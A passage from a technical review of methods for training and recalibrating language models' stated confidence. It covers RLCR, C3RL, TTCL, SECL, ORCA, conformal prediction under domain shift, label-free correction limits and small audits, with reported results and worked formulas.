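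One possible reason is that a small model often lacks the information to answer factual questions, so training on them gives it plenty of practice at stating low confidence. Damani's HotpotQA training deliberately created this situation by removing paragraphs. RLCR's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.34 after training on HotpotQA and 0.54 after training on mathematics, which fits this explanation. Nobody has tested the explanation by varying only the share of unanswerable questions.

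### Learning from repeated samples

RLCR needs a correct answer for every training question. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, did without them by teaching the model to predict how far its own samples agree. For each training question, the model writes several responses and judges each one. The judgement $s_i$ is the probability that it gives to "Yes" when asked whether response $i$ is correct, much like P(True). The target for an answer $a$ is its share of the total,

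$$t(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = a}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Training moves the probability of "Yes" towards this target. It also makes the model more likely to write responses with high targets. After training, asking the model one short extra question gives a score that would otherwise require many samples.

The training questions came from nine datasets of school mathematics, science, logic and common sense. Huang and colleagues tested three models on three new datasets. The ECE fell in all nine model-dataset pairs, while the AUROC rose in six and fell in three.

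| Model | Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object counting | 0.279 | 0.097 | 0.538 | 0.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Object counting | 0.724 | 0.058 | 0.681 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 0.624 | 0.189 | 0.725 | 0.698 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Object counting | 0.473 | 0.046 | 0.504 | 0.676 |
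| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MathQA | 0.132 | 0.043 | 0.789 | 0.661 |

The third new dataset, ARC-Challenge, is the harder part of a science collection whose easier part was in the training data, and MathQA resembles the school mathematics in that data. These shifts are far milder than the one from mathematics to trivia. Before this training, Qwen also answered 89% of school mathematics questions correctly but gave "Yes" an average probability of only about 2%, so even a crude upward correction would have helped a great deal. The training target also teaches a model to be confident in a mistake if it repeats that mistake in nearly every sample.

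In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (April 2026) showed that this kind of training can easily fail. He preregistered the experiment, including the result that would make him stop. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The training target for each question was a written confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Unlike Huang's target, this one requires knowing the correct answers.

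To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct. That removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, and left 1,107 whose targets were mostly 95%. The model learned to give 95% confidence on almost every question. Its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so Cacioli stopped as planned.

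He then repeated the training without the filter, as an exploratory test outside the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. When he assigned the same targets to questions at random, it was 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practising the format. The model now used almost only two confidence values. At 95% confidence, 77.1% of answers were right, and at 5%, 22.3% were. An operator could use these scores to sort answers into two groups but could not set a threshold for 95% accuracy.

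Cacioli estimates that the trained confidence lost about 22.5% of the information in ten samples. The ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999, but it counts correct answers, so an operator could not compute it for a new question without the answer key. This makes the comparison unfair to the trained score. A probe on a middle layer, which does not need the key once it is fitted, reached an AUROC of 0.837.

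The trained confidence transferred only weakly to the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.616 compared with 0.535 before training. Accuracy there apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe after training on trivia alone. The model's answer format had changed, so the program read its answers by different rules, and Cacioli treats the gain as no more than suggestive.

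### Spending computation according to confidence

Trained confidence could also make repeated sampling more useful. Weighting votes by untrained signals brought no significant improvement in Althoubi's tests. Damani and colleagues let the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by the confidence the model stated. Averaged over HotpotQA and the six other datasets, this was more accurate than plain voting, picking the most confident answer, or weighting votes by token probabilities. They show the gain only as curves, so its exact size is unclear. Judging the same answer several times and averaging the confidence scores lowered the Brier score only modestly.

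If a question has only one right answer, a model's average confidence scores for all the different answers should add up to no more than 1. For RLCR, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on new datasets, so the model could be confident in several contradictory answers there.

Huang's experiment allows a more direct test of whether calibration training produces better weights for voting. With 16 samples, weighting by the trained model's score raised accuracy over plain voting by an average of 0.7 percentage points across three models and three new datasets. Weighting the same responses by the untrained model's score raised it by 0.5 points, so most of the small benefit came without calibration training. A vote compares answers to the same question, so correcting scores that are all too high or too low hardly affects the result.

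Calibration should matter more when a system has to decide how many samples to draw. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) combines a training method called C3RL with a stopping rule. C3RL gives one reward for a correct answer and another for confidence that matches correctness. The model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, earning $\beta$ for a right answer rated above 5 or a wrong answer rated 5 or below, and losing $\beta$ otherwise. A third reward adds points when the trained model solves a question that the original model failed in all ten attempts, and subtracts points when it fails one that the original model solved in all ten.

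Stating a confidence above 5 earns $\beta(2p-1)$ on average and stating 5 or less earns $\beta(1-2p)$, so the model should go above 5 whenever $p$ is more than one half. The reward is the same for a 6 and a 10, but Yang and colleagues argue that C3RL teaches finer distinctions than RLCR, which pushed models towards the ends of the scale in their tests. In theory, RLCR's reward does not favour the extremes, and Damani's model often used middle values on HotpotQA.

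Whether C3RL or RLCR was better calibrated depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, C3RL had a lower ECE than RLCR on two collections of exam questions outside the training data, AGIEval (0.154 against 0.205) and MMLU (0.092 against 0.175), with slightly higher accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, C3RL was more accurate but worse calibrated on average across these two collections and the in-domain test (ECE of 0.159 against 0.112). Self-consistency over ten samples from the Qwen model without either kind of training still ranked answers better than both methods on both exam collections, but used ten times the compute.

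The stopping rule adds up the confidence of all samples that give the same answer, on a scale from 0.1 to 1 per sample. If the leading answer has a total of $w_1$ and the runner-up $w_2$, the system computes

$$P_{\text{lead}} = \frac{\int_0^{0.5}x^{w_2}(1-x)^{w_1}\,dx}{\int_0^{1}x^{w_2}(1-x)^{w_1}\,dx}$$

and stops when this exceeds a threshold. As long as only one answer has appeared, the formula reduces to $1 - 0.5^{\,w_1+1}$. Three matching answers with a confidence of 0.9 each give 0.92. If each has a confidence of 0.3, it takes nine of them to reach the same value.

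On three text datasets that C3RL had not used in training, this rule needed 5.2 samples per question to match the roughly 78% accuracy of a vote over 64 samples. A rule that only counts matching answers needed 12.9. On questions about images, the two rules needed 7.1 and 15.2 samples. The researchers set each rule's threshold so that its accuracy matched the full vote on the test questions, which an operator without graded answers could not do. Two of the three text datasets, on school mathematics and formal logic, resemble C3RL's training data.

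The savings came from questions where the model quickly became confident. When the rule stopped within four samples, continuing to 64 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On the remaining questions, continuing to 64 raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%. The training did matter here, because with the untrained model the rule was hardly better than counting matching answers.

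## Adjusting confidence to a new domain without labelled answers from it

Training a model to state accurate confidence carries over only partly to new subjects. An operator who runs the model in a new domain soon has many questions from that domain, along with the model's answers and confidence scores, but nobody has checked which answers are right. The methods compared below try to adjust the scores without those checks.

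| Approach | What it computes | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from agreement | A score that predicts whether a second answer would match the first | The more often a model repeats an answer, the more likely it is to be right | The model repeats wrong answers |
| Updating during use | Small changes to the model, or to a classifier that reads its hidden states | The signal that guides the changes is better than the current score | The signal is no better, or earlier questions distort later scores |
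| Reweighting old graded answers | A new threshold that gives more weight to old questions resembling the new ones | The model does equally well on similar questions in both domains | The same kind of question has become harder or has different right answers |

### Predicting agreement from a single answer

Self-consistency needs no graded answers, but it needs many samples for every question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do the sampling in advance, on unlabelled questions, and use it to fit a score that needs only one answer in use. The model answers each question twice. Let $B$ be 1 if the two answers match and 0 if not, and let $S$ be the chance that a second answer matches the first. A single $B$ reveals little about $S$ for that question, but for all questions with the same initial score $U$,

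$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

If the second answer matches on 140 of 200 questions with a score near 0.9, the average self-consistency at that score is about 0.7.

The first stage produces an initial score, which can be the sequence probability or the output of a probe trained to predict from the hidden state whether the answers will match. The second stage converts this score into a share of matches, using isotonic regression on a separate set of questions. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises.

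Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. The table gives the ECE measured against correct answers. The unlabelled questions came from the dataset used for testing in the "same data" columns, and from other languages or datasets in the other columns.

| Score | Mathematics, same data | Facts, same data | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New factual dataset |
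|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, unchanged | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Sequence probability after the second stage | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Probe trained on matches, then the second stage | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency over 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

For the language test, the researchers split mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance. They fitted the score on one group and tested it on the other. The probe's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for unadjusted sequence probability. Between two mathematics datasets, the probe had almost no advantage, and adjusting sequence probability made it worse.

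An operator can reduce this loss by refitting the method on questions from the new domain, since it needs no grades. The "same data" columns correspond to this case. Refitting would lower the probe's ECE from 0.095 to 0.046 on mathematics and from 0.157 to 0.119 on facts. In these tests, fitting used 400 questions with two answers each.

Refitting improves calibration more than it improves ranking. The probe's AUROC, averaged over all combinations of model and dataset, was 0.685, compared with 0.655 for sequence probability and 0.836 for self-consistency over 100 samples. A gate that relies on a single answer therefore gains little from the probe.

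Zollo and colleagues also prove that, as the number of unlabelled questions grows, the error in predicting self-consistency shrinks towards zero. This holds only if those questions come from the domain where the score is used. For correctness $Z$ and final score $C$, the proof leaves a second term:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

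If answers with a score of 0.8 have an average self-consistency of 0.8 but only 60% of them are right, the last term is the difference, 0.2, and more unlabelled questions will not reduce it. On factual questions, the same two stages had an ECE of 0.064 when fitted to graded answers, about half their ECE when fitted to agreement.

### Training the model on the new questions

Test-Time Calibration Learning (TTCL) also learns from agreement, but it changes the model itself. Zhang and colleagues developed it after finding that RLCR training on mathematics left Qwen3-8B badly overconfident about facts.

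1. The model answers each unlabelled question 32 times and states a confidence each time.
2. Responses that give the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
3. The share of responses that give an answer becomes the target for its confidence. If 8 of the 32 responses give an answer, its target is 0.25. A response with confidence $c_i$ and target $\tilde{p}_i$ earns $-(c_i - \tilde{p}_i)^2$.
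4. The first reward trains only the reasoning and the answer, and the second trains only the stated confidence.
5. After each pass through the questions, the system mixes the new shares into the stored ones with a weight of 1%.

The last step prevents a feedback loop. If the targets came straight from the latest responses, training would make the answers more alike, which would raise the targets, until the model gave one answer with a confidence near 1. With a weight of 1%, the original model's shares still make up about 90% of the targets after ten passes. The model therefore mostly learns to state how often the original model gave each answer.

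The table shows Qwen3-8B after RLCR training on mathematics. Each cell gives the value before and after TTCL.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.6%, 15.0% | 0.730, 0.290 | 0.658, 0.863 |
| HotpotQA | 14.1%, 18.4% | 0.633, 0.292 | 0.696, 0.772 |
| TriviaQA | 25.7%, 29.3% | 0.599, 0.426 | 0.691, 0.823 |
| SimpleQA | 2.8%, 3.9% | 0.768, 0.270 | 0.591, 0.712 |

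These are large gains in both calibration and ranking, but the confidence scores are still far too high. On SimpleQA, 4% of the answers were right, while average confidence was about 31%, assuming nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. The earlier RLCR training did not clearly improve calibration. When Zhang and colleagues applied TTCL to the original Qwen3-8B instead, the ECE was lower on Natural Questions (0.190) and TriviaQA (0.226) but higher on the other two datasets.

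They trained and tested on the same questions, so the results do not show how reliable the scores would be on new questions from the same domain. Their main comparison with other label-free methods also leaves out self-consistency, which an operator could compute directly from the 32 responses.

Using the share of votes as the target matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also tried RLCR's reward with the most common answer in place of the answer key, so that an answer that wins with 9 of 32 votes counts as certainly right. On Natural Questions, this gave the original Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.751, compared with 0.190 for TTCL.

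They also prove that TTCL's training objective differs from the ideal one by at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between an answer's share and its true chance of being correct. Both objectives are averages of squared errors between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the bound holds trivially once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. Measuring $\varepsilon$ would require graded answers.

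### Updating only when the questions change

Continuous training is expensive, and it may be unnecessary while the questions stay the same. SECL, which Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, introduced, watches for a change and then trains on the next 50 questions. The warning sign is the entropy $H$ of the model's output, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. The system adds up how far entropy exceeds its running average $\bar{H}$, less a small tolerance of 0.05:

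$$m_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(H_s - \bar{H}_t - 0.05\bigr)$$

Training starts when this sum is more than 3 above its lowest value so far. Because this alarm responds to rising entropy, it could miss a new domain in which the model is confidently wrong.

The training target comes from P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Models tend to approve any answer they see, so SECL also asks about the alternatives and compares:

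$$c^{*} = \frac{\exp(P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(P_{\text{True}}(b)/\tau)}$$

The sum covers the chosen answer $a$ and the other options, and $\tau$ is a constant set for each model. Suppose P(True) is 0.9 for the chosen answer and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the others. With $\tau = 0.7$, the target is 0.37. If the model had stated 0.85, SECL would limit the correction to 0.15 and apply half of that, so this question would train the model towards 0.775 rather than all the way to 0.37. The update changes a small set of added weights, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's size, and these changes accumulate from question to question.

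Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions that moved from school mathematics to MMLU, then to school science, and then to TruthfulQA. They also ran the stream in reverse order.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | ECE with SECL, reverse order | AUROC before | AUROC of the target $c^{*}$ | AUROC with SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
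| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

SECL trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions and lowered the ECE of every model in both orders. But its ranking of answers got worse in three of the four cases, and the target score ranked answers better than the trained confidence did in all four. Computing the target score takes about six passes through the model per question, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 for SECL. For a gate, the better ranking is probably worth the extra passes.

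The order of the questions also mattered. Reversing it more than doubled Llama 3.1-8B's ECE. Two initially identical copies of a system could therefore give the same answer different confidence scores after processing different questions, and a threshold chosen for one might not suit the other.

The published formula also caps the target: because P(True) cannot exceed 1, the target for a question with four options cannot exceed 0.58 when $\tau = 0.7$, the value for Llama 3.2-3B. This helps remove false certainty, and after SECL no answer from that model had a confidence above 0.9. An operator who took the scores literally and required 95% confidence would reject every answer from it.

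When Hedna and colleagues replaced the training target with self-consistency over ten samples, the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, far worse than without training. Differences in the models and questions may explain why the other two studies got good results with agreement. Zollo and colleagues used reasoning models whose agreement matched accuracy fairly well, with an average ECE of 0.090. Llama 3.2-3B is a small non-reasoning model, and a quarter of its questions were about common misconceptions.

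P(True) is not always better calibrated than stated confidence either. On Qwen 2.5-3B, the P(True) target was worse calibrated at every $\tau$ tested, and SECL brought no improvement. Hedna and colleagues chose their four main models because the target was better calibrated than stated confidence on them, which they could know only from graded answers.

### Updating within a single answer

ORCA, from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, leaves the language model alone and updates a probe while the reasoning is in progress. The probe decides when the reasoning can stop. At step $t$, it reads the average hidden state $\phi_t$ and computes

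$$s_t = \sigma(W_{t-1}\cdot\phi_t + b)$$

If $s_t$ reaches a threshold, the system stops and returns the current answer. Otherwise it treats the step as "not correct yet", with a target of 0, and adjusts the weights by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that would have lowered the score:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W\,(s_t - 0)^2$$

Later steps that resemble the rejected ones get lower scores, so the probe doesn't signal a stop until a hidden state looks different. The weights return to their starting values for the next problem. Developers learn these values beforehand by simulating the updates on 3,000 problems. A statistical test on another 1,000 problems sets the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of stops come too early. ORCA needs no questions from the new domain.

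"Savings" are the share of reasoning steps that the system skips by stopping early. For example, stopping after 33 of 100 steps gives savings of 67%. The table compares a fixed probe with the version of ORCA that first compresses the hidden states. The developers fitted both probes on mathematics.

| Test | Savings, fixed probe | Error rate | Savings, ORCA | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same sources as training | 38.0% | 10.5% | 41.4% | 10.3% |
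| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 0.8% | 67.0% | 2.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.3% | 27.0% | 66.5% | 21.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 5.0% | 29.5% | 10.0% |

The rise from 24.8% to 67.0% on MATH-500 is the paper's main result for new data. The comparison somewhat overstates ORCA's advantage, because the fixed probe made less than a tenth of the errors it was allowed. A lower threshold would have let the probe stop earlier too, although an operator without grades could not have known that this was safe. At equal error rates on familiar data, ORCA's advantage was only 3.4 percentage points, or 9.5 for a simpler version that doesn't compress the hidden states.

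On GPQA, the error rate was twice the permitted 10%, even with ORCA. Savings were about two thirds on both MATH-500 and GPQA, so the operator could not tell from them that the GPQA answers were much worse.

The error rate also leaves out every problem that the model never solves, since stopping earlier cannot make those worse. An error rate of 2.1% therefore does not mean that 97.9% of the answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B only processed it to supply the hidden states, so the savings are in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rather than Qwen2.5-32B's.

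### Conformal prediction

ORCA's error limit failed on GPQA because the test behind it assumes that new problems are like those used to set the threshold. Conformal prediction, a more general method, depends on the same assumption. It uses scores to build a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

For a multiple-choice question $X_i$ with right answer $Y_i$, let $f(X_i)_{Y_i}$ be the probability that the model gives to the right option. Its nonconformity score is

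$$S_i = 1 - f(X_i)_{Y_i}$$

A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. The operator computes this score for $n$ old graded questions, chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and takes as her threshold $q$ the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. For a new question, the set $\hat{C}$ contains every option whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most $q$. Then

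$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in \hat{C}(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any number of old questions and any model, however badly calibrated, provided that the old questions and the new one are exchangeable. This means that swapping them would not change the probability of the data, as when all the questions are drawn at random from one domain. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Medical questions that follow a thousand questions about Wikipedia are not exchangeable with them, so the bound may not hold.

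Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a gate.

### Giving more weight to similar questions

If only the mix of questions changes, the operator can make the old mix resemble the new one. Each old question gets a weight equal to how much more common such questions are in the new domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate these weights in three steps. An embedding model converts every question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell old questions from new ones. If it gives an old question a probability $\hat{p}$ of coming from the new domain, that question's weight is

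$$\hat{w} = \frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

When there are as many old questions as new ones, a $\hat{p}$ of two thirds gives a weight of 2, and a $\hat{p}$ of one third gives a weight of 0.5. The method also adds an imaginary question with an infinite score and a weight equal to the largest other weight. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches $1-\alpha$ of the total, and it applies to the whole batch of new questions. The imaginary question makes this threshold more cautious when a few questions have most of the weight.

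Suppose we have nine old questions with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 and a miss rate of 20%. Three of the harder questions resemble the new domain.

| Nonconformity score | Weight | Cumulative share, equal weights | Cumulative share, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 (five questions) | 0.5 each | 50% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 60% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 90% | 82% |
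| Infinite (imaginary question) | 2 | 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the share reaches 80% at a score of 0.8, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. With the new weights, the threshold is 0.9, so a probability of 0.1 is enough. If the model gives six options the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the set grows from two options to three. If the three similar questions had weights of 8 instead of 2, the finite scores would account for only 77% of the total, short of the required 80%. The threshold would then be infinite, and the set would include the correct answer only because it contained all six options.

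Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models, mostly from the Llama-2 generation, on MMLU questions in 17 subjects. They set thresholds on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, aiming for 90% of the answer sets to contain the right answer. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell far below this target on some pairs, and several models fell below it on more than half. Reweighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for every model, helped most where the shortfall was largest, and made the sets only modestly larger, but some pairs stayed below 90%. The paper shows these results as charts, without exact values.

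An operator might accept an answer when the prediction set contains a single option and send the rest to a reviewer. The 90% guarantee applies to all sets together, so the accepted answers can be right less often than that. If 60% of the questions get sets with several options that always include the right answer, the single-option sets need to be right only 75% of the time to reach 90% overall. Larger sets under domain shift also mean that more questions go to reviewers.

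### What unlabelled questions cannot reveal

Reweighting assumes that the model does equally well on similar questions in both domains. Lin and colleagues' lower bound on the share of sets that contain the right answer drops as this assumption fails, and estimating the drop requires right answers from the new domain. The financial texts in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would break the assumption because the filings and the news follow different labelling rules. A system could not learn the rule for news from the filings, however they were weighted.

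Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that this limit applies to any correction of a score from unlabelled data alone. Suppose a model answers the same tax questions for users in two countries, with identical answers and scores. Because the laws differ, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time in one country and 70% in the other. The correction must give both countries the same adjusted score, which will be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. Agreement between samples doesn't solve this either, because samples that all share an error agree just as much as samples that are all correct.

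Graded answers from an old domain can help adjust confidence in a new one. Dey and colleagues train a probe on these answers, apply it to ungraded answers from the new domain, and fit a step function from the original confidence score to the probe's predictions. In six shifts of difficulty, task or subject, with two models of about 3 billion parameters, this lowered the average squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a function fitted on the old grades. Using the probe's predictions directly lowered the error further in all six cases. The correction was less dependable elsewhere. On harder mathematics problems, it helped Llama but was slightly worse for Qwen than the function fitted on the old grades.

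How well such a correction works depends on whether the probe's errors cancel out. Dey and colleagues constructed three probes with the same overall error. Two were too high on some answers and too low on others with the same score, so their errors cancelled out and the correction was nearly perfect. The third was too high by 0.08 everywhere, and the whole error remained after correction, however many ungraded answers they used. Without grades from the new domain, an operator cannot tell which kind of probe she has.

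### What a small audit adds

Grading a random sample of accepted answers is the most direct check. If the true error rate among accepted answers were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 of them would be just under 5%. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is therefore fairly good evidence that the gate meets a 95% target. If the sample contains a few errors, the operator must grade more answers or raise the threshold.

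An audit can also decide whether to replace an old score with a corrected one. Dey and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. For each graded question $j$, let $D_j$ be the squared error of the corrected score minus that of the old score, and let $B$ be the largest difference possible. The test starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by

$$1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}$$

where $s$ is the share staked. It averages the outcome over five stakes from 0.05 to 0.9. If the corrected score is no better, the money does not grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The operator therefore adopts the correction only if the average reaches 20 (or more, if she tests several corrections).

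Suppose every answer has a score of 0.9, only half are right, and the correction lowers all the scores to 0.5. By this formula, 48 graded answers, half of them right, are enough to adopt the correction. Smaller improvements need many more graded answers. When Dey and colleagues replayed the decision 47,400 times with real scores and samples of different sizes, the betting test adopted a better score in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.

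A calibrated score can still hide errors that follow a pattern. In one of the paper's examples, every answer has a score of 0.8 and 80% are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. To find such patterns, the audit computes the residual $r$ for each graded answer, which is 1 or 0 for right or wrong, minus the score. It then averages products over pairs of different questions,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,r'\,k(Z,Z')\bigr]$$

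where $k$ measures how similar the two questions and answers are. In the example, the residuals are −0.8 for time conversions and 0.2 for everything else. If $k$ is 1 for two questions of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.051, which reveals the pattern. If $k$ is always 1, the average is zero. The audit therefore finds only patterns that its measure of similarity can pick up, and a negative result does not rule out others.

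Lower error in the scores does not guarantee better decisions. In one test, a wrong answer counted as ten times as bad as a review, so the gate accepted answers with a score of at least 0.9. A correction lowered Qwen's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73.0% to zero. Operators should therefore count how many answers would still pass before switching to a corrected score.
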